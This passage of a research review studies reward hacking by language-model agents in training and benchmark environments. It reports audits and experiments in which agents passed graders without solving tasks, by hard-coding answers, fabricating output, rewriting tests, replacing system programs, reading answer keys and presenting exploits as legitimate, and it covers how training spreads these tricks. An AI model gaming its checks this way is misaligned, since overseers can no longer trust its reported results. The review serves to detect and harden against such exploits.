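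Another flaw in the same suite came from a single source, the language model that helped score the office tasks. It was too lenient about malformed tool calls, which contributed to repeated collapses in training. One attempt received full marks even though the software had rejected its calls 90 times over 144 turns. Zhang and colleagues changed the grading to give credit only for successful calls, and eventually ended any attempt at its first malformed call and gave it zero reward.

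### Exploits in terminal tasks

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for exploits of every kind in 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. In these tasks, an agent works through a command line, for example to configure a service or train a model. The team told language models to look for ways to pass the grader without solving the task, and ran more than 40,000 attempts. A language-model judge sorted the results and found at least one apparent exploit in 395 tasks. After a second, more thorough round of attacks and some manual checks, the team confirmed that an agent could pass 331 tasks without solving them.

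In June, the same six researchers reported in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) that 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%, were hackable. That total counts 108 tasks twice because the benchmarks overlap, so the rate is about 17% of the 1,860 distinct tasks. They also inspected the first 49 environments with a reported exploit by hand and found no false alarms.

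The April figures for each benchmark, which include the overlapping tasks, were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Hackable tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, original | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |

Bercovich and colleagues also sorted the 3,632 successful exploit attempts into 11 classes. One attempt can belong to several.

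| Class | What the agent did | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | passed the tests with no real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Output spoofing | fabricated the expected output | 1,071 | 29% |
| Constraint loophole | met the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | 23% |
| Structural extraction | read the grader's code or an answer key | 529 | 15% |
| Binary hijacking | replaced or altered system programs | 428 | 12% |
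| Algorithmic simplification | used a trivial method that happened to pass | 339 | 9% |
| Mutable-input tampering | changed shared data | 322 | 9% |
| Keyword gaming | added useless code to satisfy a text check | 312 | 9% |
| Metric spoofing | manipulated a timer, counter or score | 236 | 6% |
| Security downgrading | weakened security while reporting compliance | 80 | 2% |
| Deceptive rationalization | presented the exploit as legitimate | 38 | 1% |

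The exploits fall into a small number of classes, which describe what the agent did rather than what was wrong with the grader. For example, a hollow implementation can pass both a grader that tests only one input and a grader that checks only that a file exists. The table is therefore good evidence of a common strategy but weaker evidence of a recurring grader flaw. It also counts attempts, which average 11 per hackable task, so a task that is easy to exploit can be counted many times.

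Bercovich and colleagues say that the exploits are specific to individual tasks rather than to the harness, which makes them harder to patch. Zhong and colleagues say that similar exploits recur across tasks and benchmarks. These claims may both be true if agents keep using the same approach but have to work out the details for each task.

A single task can also have several flaws that need separate fixes. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed fake packages with the right names, others started a dummy process, and others replaced the program that reports the resolutions.

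An audit that relies on a language-model judge could miss many exploits by agents that don't explain what they are doing. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 could tell exploits from honest work. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw just the actions and their results.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that a broader audit, *BenchJack* (May 2026), found 219 flaws in 10 agent benchmarks and sorted them into 8 classes. The average of about 27 flaws per class suggests that designers repeatedly make the same kinds of mistakes, but the totals don't show whether each class appears in most of the benchmarks or is concentrated in one or two.

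### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Rajan's own audit compares programs by running them. It began with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real GitHub issues. For each task, Rajan gave an attacking model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. The model proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran these patches against the tests and set aside any that repeated the reference patch. Another model wrote a script to run the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference patch on any of these inputs.

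| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, mean of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference patch, mean of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same throughout, so the difference between 22.4% and 57.8% comes from the attacker. In its three runs with the reference patch, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 49 tasks at least once. A suite that seems sound when its developers audit it with one model may have many graders that the next model they train can exploit.

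The last column is a stricter measure. A patch that differs from the reference only on inputs the issue never mentions might be a valid alternative fix. A person read and labeled all the weaker attacker's passing patches, and counting only those labeled as genuine hacks would give a rate of 16.3%. The stronger attacker's patches had no such review.

Comparing passing attacks with the reference patch also keeps an audit from counting correct solutions as exploits. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" across three runs reproduced that patch. The model may have remembered the fix from training, or the correct fix may have been the shortest way to pass.

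Several of the wrong patches detected when a particular test was running or handled only the exact names and values in the test. The details differed from task to task, as in the terminal benchmarks. The sample is small and comes from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, so it shows little about how these flaws are distributed across projects.

Rajan also checked whether agents on a public leaderboard did better on hackable tasks. Across 134 submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Whether Sonnet 5.5 could pass a task at all explained most of this gap. When Rajan pooled three runs and compared hackable tasks only with other tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, a modest difference remained (p = 0.014). High scores on a task are therefore poor evidence that its grader is weak.

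### Wrong fixes in training data

Attacks show what a grader would accept, but not what it has rewarded in training, so Rajan examined patches that developers had used to train agents. SWE-smith is a suite of coding tasks in which a pipeline inserts bugs into real projects and a language model writes the issue reports. Its developers selected 5,016 attempts whose patches passed the tests, used them to train a coding agent by imitation, and released them.

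Rajan tested 873 of these patches, one per task from 12 repositories, after excluding patches identical to the reference. Of these, 530 gave a different result from the reference on at least one input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue described. A language model then classified 60 of the 169 as wrong fixes (6.9% of all patches tested), 91 as harmless differences and 18 as unclear.

A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first model had judged wrong and identified 32 others, so the rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. For R2E-Gym, another coding suite, Rajan tested 485 patches from five repositories and found 26 wrong fixes, or 5.4%.

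No person labeled any of these cases. Models from one family wrote the test inputs and did all the reviewing, so the reviewers' agreement could partly reflect shared mistakes. The 12 SWE-smith repositories were not a random sample of the suite's 123. The rates slightly overstate the share of wrong fixes in the training data because they leave out patches identical to the reference. Those made up 7% of the SWE-smith patches that Rajan could extract and 14% of those from R2E-Gym. The rates could also be too low, since a dozen inputs can easily miss an error.

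The wrong fixes included a patch that handled only the exact path in a test, one that recognized the tests' random numbers and looked up the answers, and one that removed security checks. Rajan gives such examples but does not count the wrong fixes by type, so it is unclear whether the 60 wrong fixes reflect a few recurring flaws or 60 unrelated gaps in the tests.

The audit also found tasks whose instructions did not match the reference solution. In 15 of the 91 harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the model-written issue more closely than the reference patch did. The tests happened to accept the agent's patch in these cases, but similar mismatches elsewhere could cause a grader to reject correct work.

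Attack success rates vary widely across newer suites. Rajan's attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though its maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing it. They succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE 1.1, 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1, and 1 of 67 from Terminal-Bench-Science. Wrong fixes were less common in agents' actual submissions. Model reviewers judged 9 of 384 rewarded patches wrong in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of agents' coding attempts, and confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from the DeepSWE leaderboard.

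Attacks can miss a flaw because they look for shortcuts. For 40 of the science tasks, Rajan corrupted the correct outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or deleting values, and sent them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and none of the earlier attacks had exploited any of those graders.

### Broken tasks in generated websites

Most of these audits examine suites that contain at least some human-written code or tests, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied websites that a language model wrote from short descriptions. They generated 500 sites and 6,842 tasks in areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare. Before any repairs, the sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that some sequence of actions within a fixed limit would satisfy the grader.

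Zhang and colleagues sorted the defects into four classes: structural (such as broken links and unreachable pages), semantic (such as invalid values and placeholder text), consistency (such as contradictory details on different pages), and feasibility (missing controls or steps that make a task impossible). Semantic and structural defects were the most common, but feasibility defects were the most likely to block a task.

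An impossible task can encourage exploits, as a false positive can. No honest attempt can succeed, so any reward for completing the task must come from a mistake in the grader. If a single attempt exploits such a mistake, GRPO would strongly reinforce the exploit.

The feasibility check shows that some sequence of actions satisfies the grader, but not that a wrong sequence would fail, so it does not detect false positives.

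### Comparing human-written and generated suites

These results might seem to show that generated environments are worse than human-written ones, but the audits counted different things.

| Origin of the environments | Example | What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People typically wrote the graders | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Bercovich and colleagues) | tasks with a confirmed exploit | 15.7% |
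| Scripts assembled human-written code, issues and tests | SWE-bench Verified (Rajan) | tasks that accept a patch with different behavior | 22.4% or 57.8%, depending on the attacker |
| A pipeline inserted bugs into human-written projects, and a model wrote the issues | SWE-smith (Rajan) | wrong fixes among rewarded patches | 6.9% |
| A model wrote the websites and tasks | 500 generated websites (Zhang and colleagues) | impossible tasks, before repair | 51.4% |

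The first row is approximate. Zhong and colleagues describe the graders in agent benchmarks as typically hand-written, but Bercovich and colleagues don't record who or what wrote the tasks in each of their five benchmarks. Their table therefore can't show whether authorship affected the rates.

None of these audits fairly compares environments built by different methods, so it is unknown whether the flaws in model-written graders are more concentrated in a few kinds than those in human-written ones, though the studies of repeated coding errors make this seem likely. In a fair comparison, people, a script that adapts existing projects and several language models would each build environments from the same list of task ideas. The same attackers would then test every version with the same number of attempts. This would show which method produces more flaws and which produces more flaws of the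 same kind.

### Repairing shared flaws

Zhong and colleagues tried to repair many environments at once with what they call a hacker-fixer loop. One model, the hacker, tries to pass the grader without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the grader to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

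The fixers shared a store of defenses. When a fixer working on one task found a defense that could apply generally, it added the defense to the store, and the fixers for the other tasks copied it. The hacker could read the grader's code, which made it better at finding weaknesses than an ordinary agent of the same ability.

The method worked very well on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics processors. All 100 tasks in the experiment used the same grading code. To test the repairs, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out. Its success rate fell from 62% before the repairs to 0% afterward. All the defenses that survived in the grader they tested came from fixers working on 13 other tasks.

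Sharing defenses among the fixers helped most when the hacker could not read the grader's code. In that case, 52% of the attacks with known strategies still succeeded without sharing, compared with 6% with sharing. When the hacker could read the code, only 2% succeeded even without sharing.

The 0% result covers only attacks that the researchers generated once and replayed against each version of the grader, so the attacking model could not adapt to the new defenses. The loop's own hacker was also still finding new exploits when the run ended. The grader had become resistant to the known attacks, but an agent that could read its code could probably still beat it.

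The loop had less effect on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, whose graders have less code in common. The success rate of known exploit strategies fell from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The smaller effect may mean that flaws shared by many graders are easier to repair than flaws unique to one, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, their known exploits and the way the researchers checked honest solutions. According to Rajan, the later repairs in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

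Some terminal tasks cannot be fixed by changing the grader. In one, the agent must securely erase a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the grader cannot distinguish the two.

### When repairs introduce new flaws

Sharing defenses can also spread their flaws. On KernelBench, the loop checked its changes only against the reference solutions, without an independent solver. Some defenses blocked a standard function that honest solutions often needed but the reference solutions did not use. By the end of the run, the grader rejected every honest attempt in the evaluation. One fixer had noticed the problem and corrected it, but later copied the faulty defense back from the shared store.

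Zhong and colleagues then had a model relax the defenses that were too strict. This restored the pass rate for honest attempts to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, while the attack success rate stayed at 0%. On Terminal-Bench, the loop did use an independent solver, but the pass rate for honest attempts still fell from 76% to 65%.

Rajan found similar problems when a model wrote new tests for coding tasks. A useful test must accept the reference patch and reject the exploit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. Those Rajan examined closely had ordinary bugs, such as importing from the wrong place or checking for the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

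Running each test on the reference patch removes tests that wrongly reject it, but leaves tests that accept everything. Rajan also asked a language model whether each test would block its target exploit. Of the 61 "yes" answers that could be checked by running the test on both the reference patch and the exploit patch, only 31 were right. In one run, the model labeled 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

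Several of the pipeline's repair runs looked up exploits by their position in a file, but a later experiment had replaced the file's contents. As a result, 19 of the 20 exploits these runs targeted were not the ones Rajan had confirmed, and the program reported no error.

Repairs are more reliable if developers run every new test on both the reference patch and the exploit. Using this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that a larger search found in SWE-smith's training data. Each test blocks a particular wrong patch, so a different wrong patch for the same task might still pass.

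For the generated websites, Zhang and colleagues had to decide which defects to repair first. They gave each one a score,

priority = λ₁ · severity + λ₂ · log(1 + dependent defects) + λ₃ · scope − λ₄ · cost,

where "dependent defects" is the number of other defects that depend on this one, "scope" is the number of pages and tasks affected, and the λs are fixed weights. Defects with many consequences therefore go to the front of the queue. After three rounds of repair, 90.7% of the tasks were feasible, and the final figure was 94.8%.

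Simple rules that checked links, data formats and similar features were much less effective. They raised the share of feasible tasks only from 48.6% to 53.2%, and the success rate of human testers fell from 36.9% to 27.2%, whereas it reached 91.4% with the full method. These figures are evidence that the full method makes tasks feasible, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many wrong attempts the repaired graders would accept.

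### How to measure correlation in a suite

The audits mostly report how many environments are flawed, which does not determine how the flaws are correlated. One way to find out is to make a table with a row for each environment and a column for each class of flaw, and to mark which flaws each environment has. The total for a column shows how often that flaw recurs. Comparing two columns shows whether the flaws tend to occur together:

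lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B)).

Suppose that in a suite of 1,000 environments, 100 have flaw A and 100 have flaw B. If the flaws are independent, about 10 environments should have both. If 40 have both, the lift is 4 (40 divided by 10), and an auditor who finds one flaw has good reason to look for the other.

The same table can show whether environments from one generator tend to share a flaw. Let p be the proportion of all environments with the flaw, and q the proportion of same-generator pairs in which both environments have it. The correlation within a generator is then

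r = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.12, r is 0.5. If five generators each wrote 200 of the 1,000 environments, about a fifth of all pairs come from the same generator. If flaws are also uncorrelated between generators, the average correlation is about 0.1. The suite is then equivalent to only about 10 independent environments for that flaw, by the formula for N_eff.

If an auditor stops searching after finding the first exploit, environments with several flaws will appear to have only one. All environments also need the same attackers and the same number of attempts, because a group that is tested more will seem to have more flaws in common. Bercovich and colleagues report totals for each class, but not how often two classes occur in the same environment. They released the attempts with the tasks, so other researchers could count this.

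A table of classes can still make flaws look more alike than they are, since two hollow implementations may exploit unrelated mistakes. A more direct test is to try an exploit from one environment in others. An auditor could first repeat the same actions, then let an agent adapt them, and finally give the agent only a general description of the strategy. Success with the same actions would be evidence of a shared flaw. If only the general description helped, the same strategy would work across the environments but exploit different flaws.

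Zhong and colleagues' attacks with known strategies resemble the last of these tests and show why it needs a control. On the original Terminal-Bench graders, attacks succeeded 50% of the time with a hint and 39% without one, so many of the successes may not have depended on the hint. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded less often with hints (62%) than without them (76%), perhaps because some hints tied it to strategies that did not work there. The auditor therefore needs to check which exploit the agent used, for example by testing whether a defense that blocks the exploit in the first environment also blocks it in the second.

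An auditor could test whether the generator is the source of a shared flaw by comparing how well exploits transfer between environments from the same generator and between environments from different generators. All the environments should use the same harness and similar tasks, because differences in either could also affect transfer. The attackers should include models from several developers, since any one model might miss the same flaws as the generator.

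## When training turns a recurring flaw into learned behaviour

Training turns a flaw in a grader into learned behaviour only if the agent sometimes triggers the flaw by chance, doing so earns more reward than an honest attempt would, and the same behaviour earns reward again in other environments. The third condition is likely to hold when the flaw recurs across a suite.

### How training reinforces a lucky exploit

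Whether an agent finds a flaw depends partly on how many attempts it makes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of triggering the flaw, a group of 8 attempts has about an 8% chance of containing an exploit, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. If 200 environments share this flaw and the agent makes 8 attempts at each, about 15 of the 200 groups would contain an exploit, all reinforcing the same trick. If each environment had a different flaw that was just as easy to trigger, about 15 groups would still contain an exploit, but each would reinforce a different trick.

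GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of G attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. On a task that is too hard to solve honestly, the one success may be an exploit, which then receives all the positive signal. On an easier task where four honest attempts also succeed, each of the five successes has an advantage of about 0.77, and the exploit receives a fifth of the positive signal.

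The incentive to exploit also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. If an exploit is rewarded with probability q and an honest attempt with probability h, and the reward is 1, the exploit earns q − h more on average. An exploit that always works earns 0.1 more than an honest attempt on a task that honest attempts solve 90% of the time, and 1 more on a task they never solve. This fits Gui's finding that models searched for leaked answers mostly on the hardest tasks.

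Ordinary coding tests also produce groups in which only false positives earn reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on short Python problems, using groups of eight programs, and checked every program that passed the original tests against a more thorough set. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, every passing program failed the thorough tests.

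### Random and systematic grader errors

A false positive does more harm if the agent can produce it again. A *random* error is equally likely for every wrong answer, or for every right one. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the task or the answer, such as its format or a particular word, so an agent can learn to trigger or avoid it.

The effect of random errors is simple to work out. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the standard analysis. Let ρ₊ be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer and ρ₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. A wrong answer then earns ρ₊ on average and a right answer earns 1 − ρ₋, so the difference is

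J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

GRPO compares attempts with each other, so only the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers determines the direction of training. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a right answer still scores 0.7 higher on average than a wrong one. These errors slow learning, but they don't reward any particular kind of wrong answer more than another.

Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

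*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic grader errors on a task where every answer could be checked exactly. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B each trained for 500 steps on newly generated problems, with four attempts per problem. The researchers planted one type of error in the grader for each run and recorded both the reward the model received and the reward a correct grader would have given.

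The results below are the percentage of single attempts that were correct on 500 new problems after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo scored 16.2%.

| Planted grader error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
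| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended well below the result it reached with an error-free grader when half of its right answers were rejected. Systematic rejections also caused little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever the grader rejected. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

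Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned reward by about step 50. When all four attempts at a problem earn reward, their advantages are zero, so the model had almost no signal left to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. Egashira and colleagues call this a *plateau*. With "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, which they call a *collapse*.

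These patterns held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, apart from a late decline in one near-miss run. They also held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All the problems were of one type and shared one grader, so the experiment shows only what can happen when every environment in a suite has the same flaw.

### Why "Certainly" was less harmful than "python"

Both keywords guaranteed a reward, so a model could have added either one to an otherwise normal answer. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", they began writing code instead, and made up the output because they had no way to run it. For the sum above, one model wrote a short program, invented a result and answered −033.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

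The difference lay in the behavior that came with each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would have received from a correct grader:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in Sₜ.

Here Sₜ is the set of answers that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage of answer y computed from correct rewards. For example, suppose two of eight answers are right. With a correct grader, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or about +0.96. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

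To test whether this quantity predicts the outcome, the researchers looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a grader that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Correct answers at the end |
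|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase that tended to go with right answers led to a plateau, whether it was common or fairly rare. A phrase that tended to go with wrong answers led to collapse if it was common. If it was rare, it usually faded before doing harm, because the model also earned reward for right answers that did not contain it. In one case of collapse, the phrase was "reason step by", which came from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions endlessly without answering.

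The grader's error rate before training could not have predicted these results. "Let me verify" initially appeared slightly more often than "add the first" but caused no lasting damage. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, allowing only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse, probably because it pushed the model's errors in one direction.

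The initial rate is a poor guide because it depends on the model as well as the grader. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that had destroyed the base model's performance had no effect on it. Conditional advantage is more informative, but calculating it requires correct rewards for a large sample of answers. Developers of a generated suite usually lack these rewards, because if they had a grader that could supply them, they wouldn't need the flawed one.

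### When an exploit works only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the planted errors less reliable. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the flaw at all and did nearly as well as with a correct grader. A likely reason is that honest answers became right more than half the time before the models had learned to write "python" often. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but this cannot explain it, because conditional advantage is calculated from correct rewards, so it does not depend on how often the flawed grader rewards "python".

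A similar comparison should apply to a suite in which only some environments have the flaw, although this experiment did not test one. In the invented suite from earlier, 200 of 1,000 environments share a flaw. If using the trick prevents the agent from doing the task, and the agent cannot tell which environments are flawed, then using the trick everywhere earns a reward 20% of the time. That is worse than honest work if honest attempts succeed more often. If the agent can recognize the flawed environments, or can try the trick after an honest attempt fails, it loses nothing in the sound ones. A trick that is compatible with honest work, such as opening with "Certainly!", has almost no downside in any environment.

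Compatible exploits are also difficult to train away. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct grader on one step in ten, the models got past the plateau and learned the task, but in most cases they kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning. With "python", preventing a collapse required a correct grader on every second step.

### Exploits that researchers did not plant

Language-model judges provide more natural cases, since one judge often grades many different tasks. In *One token to fool LLM-as-a-judge*, Zhao and colleagues found that some judges would approve an answer consisting only of a colon or a stock opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model trained against such a judge, 94.26% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". The judge's weakness did not depend on the question, so the same non-answer earned reward across the whole training set.

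Whether a model discovers a flaw can still depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which a model trained on mathematics problems against a judge. Five of the ten separate runs collapsed, mostly because the model began submitting empty answers. In a third study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two.

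The training recipe also affects how soon exploits become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on coding problems with one of two known loopholes, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. Among runs with the same starting model, those with more attempts per problem reached it sooner, as the calculation for groups of 8 and 64 would suggest, and so did those that ordered the problems from easy to hard.

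Deng and colleagues used some of these runs to build a simulator. It tracks the probabilities that the model will solve each problem, exploit it or do something else, and the outcome on one problem can change the probabilities for the others. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median takeover step for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%. The simulator's accuracy is indirect evidence that a trick reinforced on one problem spreads to others. But all the problems in a run had the same loophole, so it is not evidence of spread between different flaws.

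Training on long agent tasks is harder to study. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders used for such tasks, but no controlled study of how those graders' errors affect training. The closest evidence comes from *MACO-RL*, in which agents exploited leaked solutions and repeatedly collapsed under a lenient judge. The team ran into these problems and then fixed them, so there was no matching run with a sound grader.

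### Do learned exploits carry over to other tasks?

A general tendency to exploit graders is a bigger problem than a trick that works on only one kind of task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for studying how such a tendency begins and whether it spreads. The task is an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. It can earn reward by solving the problem, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check against the original problem, not used in training, shows whether the model actually solved it.

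Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning, and only two learned to exploit it. They then gave the other six preliminary training by imitation, using 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, usually after o4-mini failed to find a real answer.

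After this preparation, two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, came to exploit the environment in 80% to 90% of attempts during reinforcement learning. The other four, including the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B, did so rarely or never. In a smaller dataset, raising the proportion of cheating examples to 5% or more was enough to start the behaviour in three small models.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating examples clearly caused the exploits. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the training, exploits stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems without cheating.

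The imitation stage therefore introduced the models to cheating, which most had not discovered by chance on their own. It also influenced which exploit they used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without any examples always changed the target.

This result is relevant to suites whose developers train agents by imitation and keep every attempt that passes a flawed grader. Rajan judged 6.9% of the sampled SWE-smith training patches to be wrong fixes, compared with the 1.2% of examples that cheated in Countdown-Code. The figures are not equivalent, because a wrong fix may be an honest mistake, while every cheating example in Countdown-Code involved tampering with a file.

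Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to see whether the exploits carried over. They showed each model up to three of the tests and hid the rest. Another language model then judged which programs had passed the visible tests by cheating, for instance by copying the expected answers into the code. Its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

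The cheating rate rose from 4% before any training to 41% afterward for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after the imitation stage to 17% after reinforcement learning. The rates were lower on harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site.

The models had learned to tamper with files, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a general disposition to exploit graders. They may be right, but they calculate the cheating rate only among programs that pass the visible tests, so the rate can also rise because honest programming gets worse. For example, a model that produces 90 honest passes and 10 cheating ones has a rate of 10%. If its honest passes fall to 15 and it cheats no more than before, the rate rises to 40%. Training did reduce honest performance on the arithmetic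 game, so a similar decline could explain part of the increase.

In a second experiment, penalizing exploits during reinforcement learning reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. This does not settle the matter, because the penalty also preserved the model's honest ability on the arithmetic game. The number of cheating programs per attempt, including failed attempts, would be better evidence.

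IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a broader set of exploits, from a study its researchers presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. They trained models on four games with deliberate loopholes. In one, the model graded its own answers with only occasional audits, and it learned to claim that it was always right. In another, it could raise its score by editing the score field in its submission. A third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, regardless of their quality.

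In the prompts chosen for the fourth game, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and the models learned to respond to the style instead of the harm. This resembles the algebra example from Shah and colleagues, in which a model learned the wrong lesson from a regularity in the tasks even though every example was correct.

In two of the games, the models found the exploit by chance and training then amplified it. The researchers also report that models that had learned one exploit could use it on new tasks and found other exploits faster. Models trained to imitate them reportedly cheated more. Finding different exploits faster would be good evidence that the models had learned something more general than a single trick. But IBM Research's account gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large these effects were or how much they varied between models.

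### An experiment in which false positives did little harm

Rajan's audit found many weak graders but could not show what training on them does, and Rajan called for a direct comparison. Zhang ran one with MBPP, a collection of short Python problems that come with about three tests each. One group of models trained on 250 problems with these weak tests, and a second group trained on the same problems with about 105 automatically generated tests each. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main predictions and the method of analysis before collecting the data.

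The main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, received 8.37 percentage points more reward when it trained with the weak tests. But on 292 new problems graded with thorough tests, it did only 0.20 points worse than its counterpart (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). About 15% of its rewarded programs were false positives, and this proportion hardly changed over 400 steps. Zhang again found no growth in 800-step follow-up runs with two other models, although one comparison was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

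The thorough tests had faults too, so not all of these false positives were bad programs. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives for the main model and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. Models not yet trained on the problems made most of the same characteristic errors. Zhang therefore concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them to look for loopholes.

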